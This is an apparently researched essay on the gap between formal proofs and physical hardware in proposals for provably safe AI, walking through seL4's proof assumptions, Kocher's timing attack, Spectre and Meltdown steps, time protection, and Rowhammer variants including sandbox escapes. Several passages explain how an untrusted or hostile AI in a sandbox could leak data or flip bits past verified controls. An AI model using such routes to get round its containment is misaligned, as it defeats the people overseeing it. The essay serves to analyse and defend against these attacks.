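# Side-channel attacks, Rowhammer and the limits of abstraction in provable AI safety

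## What does provably safe AI promise, and what does a proof about a computer assume?

Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked logic, that a model of a system satisfies a written specification. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, cryptographic code and processor designs, and some AI researchers want to make it the basis for controlling very capable AI. The model is a mathematical description of the system, its surroundings and its attacker. A real attacker acts on the physical machine, so if the machine does something the model leaves out, an attack can succeed even though the proof contains no mistake. Timing attacks (1996), Rowhammer (2014) and Spectre and Meltdown (2018) all exploited such behaviour.

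Models leave things out because engineers build computers in abstraction layers, levels of description that each hide the details of the level below. At the program level, reading a variable only returns a value. At the level of the processor's instruction set, the documented behaviour that software relies on, a load instruction copies the value from a memory address into a register. Below that is the microarchitecture, the internal machinery that the instruction set does not describe. At this level, the value may come from a cache, a small fast memory close to the processor core, or from main memory, which takes far longer. At the circuit level, each bit in main memory is a charge on a tiny capacitor. At the physical level, charge leaks, neighbouring cells disturb one another, and the device gives off heat and radio waves.

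A side channel is an unintended route, such as running time or power use, by which a system reveals information. One example is the time a load takes. The instruction set does not specify this time, but a program with a clock can measure it, work out whether the number was already in the cache, and so learn something about what another program has been reading. Rowhammer exploits the disturbance between memory cells to change data, whereas a side channel only reveals it. A proof about a program covers neither effect unless the model includes the lower layer's behaviour.

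### The 2023 proposal

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose basing AI safety on proofs of this sort. They worry that a hostile AI more intelligent than people will find any security hole that people leave. But however intelligent it is, an AI cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so they want powerful machines to refuse any program that comes without a proof of safety.

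The software half of the plan is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, and Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending it to whole AI systems. The other half is provably compliant hardware, their term for hardware proved to meet a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a graphics chip that runs only proof-carrying code. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks an action against formal rules before allowing it. For example, a DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof that the product is harmless. "Meta-contracts" govern who may write or change the contracts.

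People would write the specifications, with AI help. AI would find the algorithms and write the code and the proof. It would not write the proof checker, so people would not have to trust the AI. Finding a proof means searching an exponentially large space of strings, while checking one is quick and mechanical. A checker for the Metamath proof language takes about 300 lines of Python (350 in Tegmark's December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*), and a person can read all of it. Nobody would need to understand the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, since networks look too messy to verify. Other AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software.

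In 2023 there was obvious reason to doubt that machines could write proofs on anything like this scale, but there is much less reason now. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

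The hardware half of the proposal is harder to assess, and it contains the strongest language. Tegmark and Omohundro write that, for software, the guarantees of compliant hardware are "analogous to immutable laws of physics", so the chip can no more run unapproved code than a perpetual motion machine can exist. In his talk, Tegmark described the aim as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

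The challenge problems at the end of the paper are much more cautious. One is to build a formalism for provably compliant hardware, to match the one that exists for software. The paper notes that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, so researchers must bound the errors of the approximation and translate them into limits on what the device will do. Another problem is to prove that a device detects every physically possible attack, and the paper suggests sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. It acknowledges that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware.

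The paper even discusses an attack that works below the level of the digital description, in which a saboteur adds a hidden capacitor to a chip and a rare instruction charges it until it opens a backdoor. It proposes protected manufacturing and designs that inspectors can check. But it never mentions Rowhammer, Spectre or side channels as a class, though it does cite a newspaper story about recovering passwords from the sound of typing, in a remark about weakest links. The omission matters because Rowhammer and Spectre exploit chips as they were designed and sold, so protecting the factory would not prevent them.

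### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro make a further claim, that nothing short of proof will do. They rest it on Gödel's completeness theorem, a result about first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms, and let φ be a sentence. Logicians use "model of T" for any mathematical structure in which all the axioms of T are true. The theorem is then:

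φ is true in every model of T if and only if T proves φ.

So if T does not prove φ, then φ is false in at least one model M of T. Tegmark and Omohundro take φ to be a safety property. Since even the largest computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if there is no proof, there must be a way to violate the property, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

However, M need not match the actual machine. Suppose a theory of a bank safe describes the lock but omits the thickness of the door. No proof exists that the safe resists a drill, so, by the theorem, there is a model in which the drill gets through. The actual door may still be a foot of steel. The missing proof shows only that the description is incomplete.

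Finiteness helps if T completely describes one finite machine, including every state and transition. All models of T are then copies of that machine, so if a safety property can't be proved from T, the machine can violate it. Knowing only that the machine is finite is not enough, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, no proof system can generate exactly the sentences that hold in all finite structures. T therefore has to fix a single structure. Whether the property holds is then decidable, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, but in the worst case intractable. A gigabyte of memory alone has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states.

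Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify general AI as safe. Omohundro gave a fair answer to arguments of this type in a comment on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He said that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because designers can choose systems suited to proof.

Even so, T may be false of the device. Suppose T proves φ and includes the axiom that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. The axiom fails on a chip where repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in the next. That chip is not a model of T, so the proof does not show that φ is true of it. The completeness theorem doesn't help, because it concerns structures that satisfy the axioms, and only measurement can show whether a chip does. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, quote the philosopher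 A. J. Ayer, who makes the same point about geometry. He says its theorems hold for whatever fits its definitions, but only observation can show whether the physical world does.

So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Tegmark and Omohundro draw. Without a proof, nobody has a guarantee, and that may be reason enough to want proofs. But their claim that a violation must exist holds only if the description of the device is complete and true.

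### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4, a microkernel, is the best example of how much a description leaves out. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as something people have managed to verify, with "gargantuan effort".

The central result, which the team completed in July 2009, is functional correctness. From any starting state and for any sequence of events, the states that the C code can reach are a subset of the states that the specification allows:

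execution(code, s, events) ⊆ execution(specification, s, events)

The code therefore does only what the specification permits. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable frameworks, and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled binary and added security properties. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors.

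In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues produced the original confidentiality proof. They assumed that all programs on the machine are malicious and work together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code and configuration. The property they proved is a form of noninterference. If the system runs twice, with only the contents of a secret partition changed between the runs, both runs must look the same to any partition that has no right to the secret.

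Whether two runs look the same depends on the formal model. In this one, a program can observe its registers, the memory it may read, and the coarse passage of time through timer interrupts. The model leaves out how long individual operations take, so if the second run takes a few microseconds longer because the secret data pushed something out of a cache, the two runs still count as identical. The theorem holds even though a program with a fine enough clock can tell them apart.

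Heiser traces this to the instruction set, which intentionally abstracts over timing. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that the kernel certainly had timing channels, including shared caches and a partition's ability to overrun its time slice by making a system call at the last moment. They left the choice of remedies to whoever deploys the system, because measures such as emptying the caches at every switch reduce performance. Researchers are still working on bringing time into the proofs.

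Timing is one entry on a longer list. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the rest:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct, as are about 1,200 lines of boot code.
- Caches and address-translation hardware, if the kernel manages them correctly, have no effect on its behaviour.
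- Devices that can write to memory directly are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality, the model of the hardware captures every channel through which information can flow. The Foundation adds: "We know this not to be the case."

The Foundation mentions the proof checker separately and with much less concern, advising readers who worry about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead. Murray and colleagues likewise call errors in the proof itself a non-issue in practice. They attribute the failures of published security proofs to unrealistic assumptions and to properties that were too weak or did not mean what people thought they meant. Tegmark and Omohundro's small trusted checker guards against invalid proofs, but not against either of these problems.

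One of the proof's assumptions soon turned out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues had cautioned that their theorem might still hold if the kernel failed to clear some register that it never reads itself. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a leak on ARMv6, the platform for which the team had verified the kernel. Arm processors keep a small piece of state, the exclusive monitor, which two special instructions use. The kernel did not clear it when switching between programs, so one program could conceivably signal to another across a boundary that was supposed to be closed. The formal model left out the monitor because the kernel didn't use it, although the monitor is an ordinary part of the instruction set.

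The same pattern holds over a longer period. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including code covered by hardware assumptions. (The exclusive-monitor leak has to count as a defect in unverified code, since the theorem stayed true.) The Foundation is not a neutral judge, but its repairs support this account. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) concentrated on validating assumptions and fixed a possible kernel crash in cache maintenance. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that, for the next version, developers fixed problems in unverified configurations and audited code outside the scope of the proofs, and that Anthropic had reported a number of the issues.

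### Claims about models and claims about machines

Murray and van Oorschot explain this pattern with a distinction from the philosophy of science between deductive claims about a model, which follow from axioms by logic, and inductive claims about the world, which rest on observation. A proof can establish the deductive claim that the model of a kernel satisfies confidentiality, but it cannot by itself establish the inductive claim that a particular device does not leak secrets.

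Observation cannot refute a sound proof. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a Rowhammer attack on a formally verified system. The theorem is still true after the attack, because it is about a formal model in which a memory cell changes only when it is written to. The attack shows that the machine does not fit that model. It is therefore a mistake for critics of verification to say that Rowhammer broke a proof, or for advocates to claim the theorem's certainty for the device. Updating the model does not solve the problem permanently. After Spectre, one can add speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them, but other undocumented features may need adding later.

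Herley and van Oorschot argue that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". An auditor of seL4 can study a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of C. Attackers can read the list too, and Gerwin Klein, explaining the seL4 proof in 2009, said that this was where an attacker would have to look. Herley and van Oorschot also argue that combining a rigorous deduction with a less rigorous observation never yields a rigorous guarantee.

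Tegmark and Omohundro call a breach of a provable contract "provably physically impossible", which conflates a logical claim with an inductive one. Logic can show that a chip's description excludes unapproved code, but the claim that the chip matches its description is inductive. The laws of physics are inductive too, but their support comes from centuries of attempts to find exceptions, and a new chip has no such record.

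Concentrating doubt in a proof's assumptions also helps more when those assumptions are narrow. An auditor given the assumption "These 340 lines of assembly are correct" knows what to read. "The hardware works correctly" covers every transistor and every physical effect in the device, and nobody reading it would think to test whether one row of memory can disturb the next. Heiser says that if the hardware is buggy, or if someone can make it misbehave by irradiation, overclocking or Rowhammer, "all bets are off".

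## How do timing attacks, Spectre and Meltdown get secrets out of correct software?

The confidentiality theorem for seL4 leaves out how long operations take. When Murray and colleagues proved it, cryptographers had known for well over a decade that running time alone can reveal a secret key. In 1996, Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to recover an entire key this way. Until then it had seemed natural to expect running time to leak much less, such as the number of 1s in the key.

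### Kocher's attack

To decrypt or sign a message, the RSA and Diffie–Hellman systems compute y^x mod n. That is, they raise a number y to a secret power x and keep the remainder after dividing by n. The attacker knows y and n and wants x. The simple method that Kocher attacks goes through the bits of x from the top. If a bit is 1, the computer multiplies the running result by y. If the bit is 0, it skips this step. Between bits it squares the result. For x = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the steps are:

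| Bit | Multiply by y? | Result | After squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | y | y² |
| 1 | yes | y³ | y⁶ |
| 0 | no | y⁶ | y¹² |
| 1 | yes | y¹³ | (finished) |

This takes three multiplications and three squarings. The exponent 8, or 1000 in binary, also takes three squarings but only one multiplication. If each operation lasts a millisecond, the first run takes 6 ms and the second takes 4 ms. Both answers are correct, but the time depends on the key.

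The total time reveals only the number of 1s, since 1101, 1011 and 1110 all take 6 ms. Kocher found their positions by using the fact that multiplying modulo n takes slightly longer for some pairs of numbers than for others. The attacker collects timings for many values of y with the same x. Suppose the attacker already knows that the first two bits are 11. For each y, the attacker can calculate the running result, y⁶, and work out how long it would take to multiply it by y. If the third bit is 1, runs in which this multiplication is slow will tend to be slow overall. There is no such tendency if the bit is 0, because the computer skips the multiplication. The attacker can then use the same timings to find the fourth bit.

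Kocher turned this into a simple test. Let t_i be the time spent on bit i of a w-bit exponent, and let e be measurement error and overhead. The total time is

T = e + t_0 + t_1 + … + t_(w−1)

After guessing the first b bits, the attacker subtracts the predicted time for those bits from every measurement. If the guesses are right, the remaining variance is Var(e) + (w − b)·Var(t), so each correct guess lowers it by Var(t). After a wrong guess, the predicted times are unrelated to the real run, so subtracting each one raises the variance by Var(t). The attacker therefore keeps the guess that leaves the smaller variance. If that guess is wrong, the attacker soon notices that later guesses no longer lower the variance, and can go back and correct it.

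Kocher tried the test on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. A modular multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds. Even so, with 250 timings, the test identified the right guess in 88.5% of 2,450 comparisons, slightly above the 84% his formula predicted. The number of timings needed grows only in proportion to the length of the exponent. Kocher had accurate measurements, though, and his attacks on some other systems, including the DSS signature standard, were still theoretical.

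### Blinding and constant-time code

Adding random delays is a weak defence, because an attacker can average them out. The number of timings needed grows roughly as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker can break a system whose timings have a standard deviation of 10 ms with 1,000 measurements. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises that to about ten million, which he did not consider an adequate margin.

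He recommended blinding instead. The computer multiplies y by a random number v before the exponentiation and multiplies the result by a correction u afterwards, where v^x · u = 1 mod n. The answer is unchanged:

(y·v)^x · u = y^x · (v^x · u) = y^x (mod n)

Blinding hides which number the computer is raising to the power x, so the attacker cannot predict which multiplications will be slow. Kocher noted that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks, and that an attacker can still learn from the average time how many 1s the exponent contains.

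Constant-time code removes the running time's dependence on the secret altogether. The programmer ensures that no secret determines which branch the program takes, which memory address it reads, or what goes into an instruction whose duration varies with its inputs. Kocher warned that this is hard, because compilers and caches can reintroduce timing differences. Always doing the multiplication and discarding the result when the key bit is 0 is not enough, because the later squarings still work on numbers that depend on the key, and their times vary.

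### Spectre

The rules of constant-time programming apply to the instructions that a program executes. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that secrets can also leak through instructions that, under the rules of the instruction set, the program never executed.

The cause is speculative execution. Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. If a branch in the program depends on that value, the processor predicts the outcome from past behaviour, saves its registers and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it restores the registers and takes the other path. Since the program's results were still correct, designers assumed that wrong predictions did not affect security.

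Take a program that protects an array with a check: if i is less than the length, read a[i]. It then uses the value it has read to pick an entry from a second table. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker calls this code several times with valid values of i, so that the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. The attacker gets the length out of the cache and supplies an i so large that a[i] is a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory.
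3. While it waits for the length, the processor predicts that the check will pass. It reads the secret byte, then reads the table entry that this byte selects, which brings the entry into the cache.
4. The length arrives. The processor discards the results and restores its registers, but it leaves the cache as it is.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 possible entries. One is fast, and its position is the value of the secret byte.

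The program has no bug, and its bounds check works in every execution that the instruction set describes. Kocher and colleagues read data at about 10 kilobytes per second with unoptimised code on an Intel tablet, and found the vulnerability in Intel, AMD and Arm processors. In a second variant, which needs no bounds check in the victim's code, the attacker trains the processor to mispredict the destination of a jump, so that the victim speculatively runs a code fragment the attacker has chosen.

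Kocher and colleagues list proof-carrying code, sandboxing and process separation among the techniques Spectre affects, because all of them rely on the processor to carry out safety checks faithfully. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a chip could verify a valid proof that a program never reads outside its array, run the program, and still leak the memory beyond the array. Constant-time cryptography has the same weakness, since its defences cover only the instructions "officially" executed. But Spectre reveals memory without changing it, so an attacker can't use it to get around a proof that a program never overwrites certain data.

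### Meltdown

Meltdown also leaves a secret-dependent trace in the cache, but it gets the secret differently. In 2018, operating systems kept the memory of the kernel, their privileged core, mapped into every program's address space because this made switching between the program and the kernel faster. A permission bit marked the kernel's memory as off limits. If a program tried to read that memory, it would trigger a fault, and the processor would discard the result.

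Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found in *Meltdown* that Intel processors acted too late on the fault raised by a forbidden read. The processors run instructions out of order, as soon as their inputs are ready, but handle a fault only when the faulting instruction's turn comes in the original order. Until then, later instructions could use the forbidden value to select a table entry and bring it into the cache. The attacker's own program does all of this, so the attacker doesn't need to find suitable code in a victim.

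Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at 123 kilobytes per second when they handled each fault as it arose, and at 503 kilobytes per second when they used an Intel feature that suppresses the faults. At the faster speed, only 0.02% of the bytes were wrong. On Linux and OS X, the kernel's mapping covered all of the machine's physical memory, so an ordinary program could read all of it. The researchers recovered passwords saved in Firefox. The attack failed on the AMD and Arm chips they tried, though they suspected that a faster version might work.

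Meltdown was easier to fix because it depends on a particular permission check coming too late. A patch called KAISER removes nearly all kernel memory from each program's address space, which leaves the attack almost nothing to read. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) recounts that KAISER already existed as a defence against a different side channel. The makers of Windows, Linux and OS X had all implemented versions of it by the time Meltdown became public. Chip designers can also make the processor check permission before it passes the data on.

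Spectre has no equivalent repair, because the victim speculatively reads memory that it is allowed to read. Blocking speculation after every branch would stop the bounds-check attack, but Kocher and colleagues expected this to slow programs severely.

### Attacks since 2018

Web browsers were especially exposed because they routinely run untrusted code. Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that read private memory from the Chrome process it was running in. Chrome deliberately made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the researchers built their own clock from a second thread that repeatedly lowered a number in shared memory.

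*Spectre is here to stay* (2019), which came out of work on Chrome's JavaScript engine, concluded that, on the hardware of the time, untrusted code could use speculation to read any memory in its own address space, which defeated all confidentiality enforced by a programming language. Languages like JavaScript use checks to stop a website's code from reading anything outside its own data, but these checks are branches, and the processor can speculate past them. The paper proved one software defence correct for a model of speculation but found no comprehensive defence for real processors. Chrome's developers therefore stopped relying on the language and began to put websites in separate processes. The paper also argued that these side channels are a consequence of optimisation rather than ordinary bugs, since a cache is only useful if it changes running time.

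Processors make predictions about data as well as about which instruction comes next, and the survey *SoK* (2021) separates the two kinds of misprediction. For example, a processor may guess that a read does not depend on an earlier write, and so briefly use a value that the program has already overwritten. A secret can leak this way just after the program erases it. *dfence* (2026) proposes a joint hardware and software defence against both this attack and the original bounds-check version, which was still an unsettled problem after eight years.

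Researchers kept finding new variants in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and some built tools to search for them automatically. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes a tool that found four new leaks in x86 processors by testing the boundaries between virtual machines, kernels and processes. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) combines Spectre in JavaScript with remote timers to extract data in the cloud, so taking accurate clocks away from untrusted code looks like an unreliable defence.

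### Contracts about leakage

Kocher and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody could know whether a given piece of code was safe on all existing processors, let alone future ones. They wanted instruction sets to define what a processor may reveal. The lfence instruction, for example, seemed to stop speculation on Intel chips, but Intel did not guarantee this in its documentation, so software could not safely depend on it. After reading a draft of the paper, Intel's engineers said they would add this guarantee to the instruction's definition.

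A full set of such promises is a hardware–software contract: a formal statement of what hardware may leak or change, on which software proofs can rely. For leakage, let C(p, s) be the information that the contract allows to escape when program p starts in state s, and let H(p, s) be everything that an attacker can measure on the real chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program p and all states s and s′,

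C(p, s) = C(p, s′) implies H(p, s) = H(p, s′)

The programmer then has to prove only that C does not depend on the secret, which implies that the attacker's measurements do not depend on it either.

Constant-time code relies on a contract in which C lists the branches the program takes and the addresses it reads. Spectre violates this contract because two runs with different secrets can have identical lists and still leave different entries in the cache. The manufacturer can redesign the chip so that it satisfies the contract, or weaken the contract by adding speculative reads to C, but then the programmer has more to prove.

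### Time protection in seL4

The seL4 researchers want the operating system to prevent timing leaks, so that security does not depend on how each program is written. In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues try to ensure that nothing one program does can affect how long another takes. They group programs into security domains and deal with shared hardware in two ways.

The kernel divides the larger caches between domains. A page's physical address determines which part of these caches it can occupy, so the kernel gives each domain pages that belong to different parts. The smaller caches and the branch predictors inside each core cannot be divided this way, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches domains. The reset takes longer if the previous domain has changed a lot of data, and that delay could leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before it starts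 the next domain. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel. With a shared kernel, two programs with separate memory could still communicate at 395 bits per second, because different system calls leave different traces in the cache.

Ge and colleagues measured how much a receiving program could learn from each symbol sent by a cooperating program. On an Intel Haswell processor, the channel through the smallest data cache carried 4 bits per symbol without time protection. With time protection, the result was consistent with no leak. The second-level cache still leaked about 0.05 bits per symbol, down from 2.7. Ge and colleagues traced most of the remaining leak to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program asks for it, which their method could not reset. On standard benchmarks, with half the cache available, time protection slowed programs by an average of 3.4% on Intel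 and 1.1% on Arm, and by 11% in the worst case.

These are good results with little overhead, but they leave out one kind of leak. Programs on different cores share buses, and no mainstream hardware can divide a bus between them, so Ge and colleagues excluded deliberate signalling between cores. They also point out that measurements can never prove that no leak exists.

One objection is that the method suits only systems with fixed schedules. If a domain could hand over the processor early, the timing of the handover would carry information, and messages between domains have to wait for the next scheduled switch. Gernot Heiser, who leads the seL4 work and co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues partly answer this. The kernel can create and remove domains while the system runs, and its users can choose which mechanisms to apply. For instance, a cloud provider worried about one customer spying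 on another may not need the fixed waiting times. That is reasonable when the victim is not trying to leak anything, but it doesn't help with an untrusted program that signals on purpose, such as a hostile AI in a sandbox, the case that worries Tegmark and Omohundro. For such programs, Ge and colleagues assume a single core, or a schedule in which only one domain runs at a time.

Proving that time protection works has taken much longer than building it. Rob Sison, who works on the proofs, writes in a July 2026 abstract, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, that they "rely entirely on a new hardware–software contract". The contract requires that the operating system be able to divide every part of the microarchitecture that affects timing, or reset it in a predictable time. The x86 and Arm processors that the Trustworthy Systems group examined do not meet this condition, and some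 have internal state that software can neither clear nor switch off. According to the group's project page, *Time Protection*, complete time protection is not possible on present hardware.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have added the missing features to an experimental processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. A new instruction, fence.t, resets the state inside a core and waits until a set time. Software can also divide the last-level cache and clear each part separately. The company PlanV is to verify the implementation of fence.t.

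On the software side, the team published a formal definition of time protection in 2023, with machine-checked proofs for a general model. The approach requires the kernel, while serving one domain, to access only memory addresses that the security policy allows. This requirement replaces reasoning about clock times. The work then stopped for lack of money and restarted with German government funding announced in January 2025.

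Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reported on progress as of September 2026. The team originally planned for the model to record each address as the kernel touched it. But many of seL4's existing proofs rely on parts of the kernel changing nothing, and constantly updating this record broke them in at least 685 places. The team now fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and aims to prove that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside it. The proof for the abstract model of seL4 was still in progress, its extension to the C code was unfinished, and verification of communication between domains was still to come. So seven years after the measurements, there was still no proof that seL4 itself prevents timing leaks, even on the processor built for the purpose.

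## How does Rowhammer change data that no program wrote, and why have defences failed?

Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in nearby rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, threatens proofs that Spectre does not affect, such as a proof that a program never overwrites certain data. It results from how DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers, stores bits.

### How a cell loses its charge

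A DRAM cell is a capacitor with a transistor that acts as its switch. A full capacitor stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others. The cells form a grid, with a wordline wire along each row and a bitline wire down each column. To read from a row, the chip raises the voltage on its wordline, which connects all the capacitors in the row to their bitlines. This drains the capacitors, so after sensing each charge, the chip immediately writes it back at full strength. Engineers call this opening, or activating, the row.

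Capacitors also leak charge, so the chip has to refresh every row repeatedly, at least once every 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 memory of the early 2010s. Refreshing a row means opening and closing it.

Each time a row opens and closes, the change in voltage makes some cells in the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. Opening a row once is harmless, but a program can make the chip open the same row more than a million times in 64 milliseconds. A susceptible cell may then lose so much charge that the next refresh reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength.

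Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, tested 129 DDR3 modules from three manufacturers for Rowhammer. Using programmable test boards, they opened each row as fast as the standard allowed and found flipped bits in 110 modules, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 openings of a row were enough to flip a bit, and in the worst module one cell in 1,700 could flip. On an ordinary Intel computer, an unprivileged program that only read from memory caused more than 22,000 flips.

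Software relies on memory reads changing no data and writes changing only the data at their target address. Rowhammer breaks both rules. Different programs usually keep their data in different rows, so a program can corrupt another's data just by reading its own.

Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells can disturb one another, and they tested for it. But looking for unusually leaky cells would not have revealed the problem. Kim and colleagues identified about a million of the leakiest cells in each of three modules, and hammering could flip at most 700 of them.

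Seaborn and Dullien (2015), of Google's Project Zero security team, used bit flips to take control of a computer. The operating system's page tables, which record the physical memory that each program may use, are stored in DRAM. A flip can change an entry so that it points to a different piece of memory. If that piece holds part of the program's own page table, the program can edit the table and give itself access to all of the computer's physical memory.

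The second exploit escaped from Native Client, a sandbox in Google's Chrome browser. Native Client ran machine code only after a checker confirmed that it followed safety rules, but a Rowhammer bit flip could alter an instruction after the check. Proof-carrying code has the same weakness if the chip checks a program once and then runs it from vulnerable memory.

### A defence with a proof

Kim and colleagues proposed a defence called PARA and calculated how well it would work. Whenever a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability p. Each neighbour therefore has a probability of p/2 of getting a refresh. If it takes N openings to flip a bit, the attack succeeds only if the neighbour misses out every time, which has probability

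(1 − p/2)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this probability is about 2 × 10^−22 for each 64-millisecond period and about 10^−13 over a year of continuous attack. Even with p five times higher, programs in a simulation ran only 0.2% slower on average.

The calculation is correct for an attacker who opens and closes one row as often as necessary. It also depends on several assumptions about the chip: that N is known, that the controller knows which rows are physically next to each other, that only those neighbours are at risk, and that the danger depends on how many times a row opens. Later work cast doubt on most of these assumptions.

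The value of N changed first. *RowPress* (Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of openings needed fell by a factor of 14 in less than a decade, as manufacturers made cells smaller. If N is 10,000, the same formula gives an attacker a 0.7% chance in each period, so the attack would typically succeed within about ten seconds. Raising p to 0.01 restores the original margin but requires ten times as many extra refreshes. This repair is easy, provided someone has measured N on that chip.

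### Target row refresh and its blind spots

Memory manufacturers chose a different defence, target row refresh (TRR). The chip counts accesses to a small number of rows and refreshes the neighbours of the busiest ones. Google (2021) recalled that Rowhammer seemed to have faded away when DDR4 memory arrived.

TRR works when an attacker repeatedly accesses only a few rows. *TRRespass* (2020) describes a tool that spreads its accesses over more rows than the chip can track. It flipped bits in 13 of 42 DDR4 modules, including some from all three major manufacturers, and in 5 of 13 mobile phones. Manufacturers had kept the details of TRR secret, but the tool found weaknesses by trial and error.

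A larger tracker would deal with that problem, but not with Half-Double, which Google announced in 2021. Kim and colleagues had thought hammering was unlikely to affect rows beyond the immediate neighbours, but Google's researchers flipped bits two rows away by accessing one row a very large number of times and the row in between a few dozen times.

TRR can supply the accesses to the row in between. When it detects hammering, it refreshes the neighbouring row, which opens that row and disturbs the next one along. The attack in *Half-Double*, by Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, uses these refreshes, so it can work even if TRR protects immediate neighbours perfectly. On fully updated Chromebooks with both TRR and error correction, it gave an ordinary program kernel privileges in less than 45 minutes on average. The researchers used a Spectre attack to check, without crashing the program, whether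 a useful bit had flipped.

### Disturbance without hammering

PARA and TRR are both based on the idea that the risk of flips depends on how many times a row is opened. Kim and colleagues had evidence for this. When they opened a row once and read from it many times before closing it, they saw no flips in the three modules they tried, so they concluded that repeated opening and closing caused the flips.

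Yağlıkçı and colleagues found that keeping a row open also disturbs its neighbours, an effect they named RowPress. They tested 164 DDR4 chips from all three major manufacturers. When a row stayed open for 7.8 microseconds each time instead of the usual minimum of 36 nanoseconds, flipping a bit took 17.6 times fewer openings on average. At 70.2 microseconds, the longest that the DDR4 standard allows, it took 159 times fewer. A single opening was enough in some laboratory tests, but only when the row stayed open for 30 milliseconds, far beyond the standard's limit.

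RowPress also affects different cells from Rowhammer. Fewer than 0.013% of the cells that flipped under RowPress also flipped under Rowhammer. On a real computer with TRR, an ordinary program using RowPress flipped bits where conventional hammering failed.

Existing defences can adapt to this effect. Yağlıkçı and colleagues limited how long a row may stay open and recalculated the danger threshold to match. That slowed PARA by a further 3.6% on average and did not slow Graphene, a defence based on counters. Again, only a number in the mathematics had to change, but nobody could have supplied the new value before the effect was known.

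Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, found a further problem that would be harder to fix. Opening a row also disturbs cells through the bitlines, which run down the columns, so one row can affect cells in as many as 3,072 others, most of which are not nearby. The team observed this in 216 DDR4 chips and four chips of HBM2, a type of stacked memory. A defence that refreshes two neighbours, or even ten, would miss nearly all of the rows at risk.

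ColumnDisturb is not yet a practical attack. At the normal refresh rate, only one of the 28 DDR4 modules would have had bit flips, and most cells needed much longer than the refresh interval to flip. But newer chips were more vulnerable, with the first flip coming up to five times sooner than in older ones. Yüksel and colleagues estimate that refreshing all of memory fast enough to protect future chips could cut a system's throughput by 42%. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would avoid most of that loss, and *ColumnKeeper* (2026) proposes further ways to reduce the overhead.

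### DDR5

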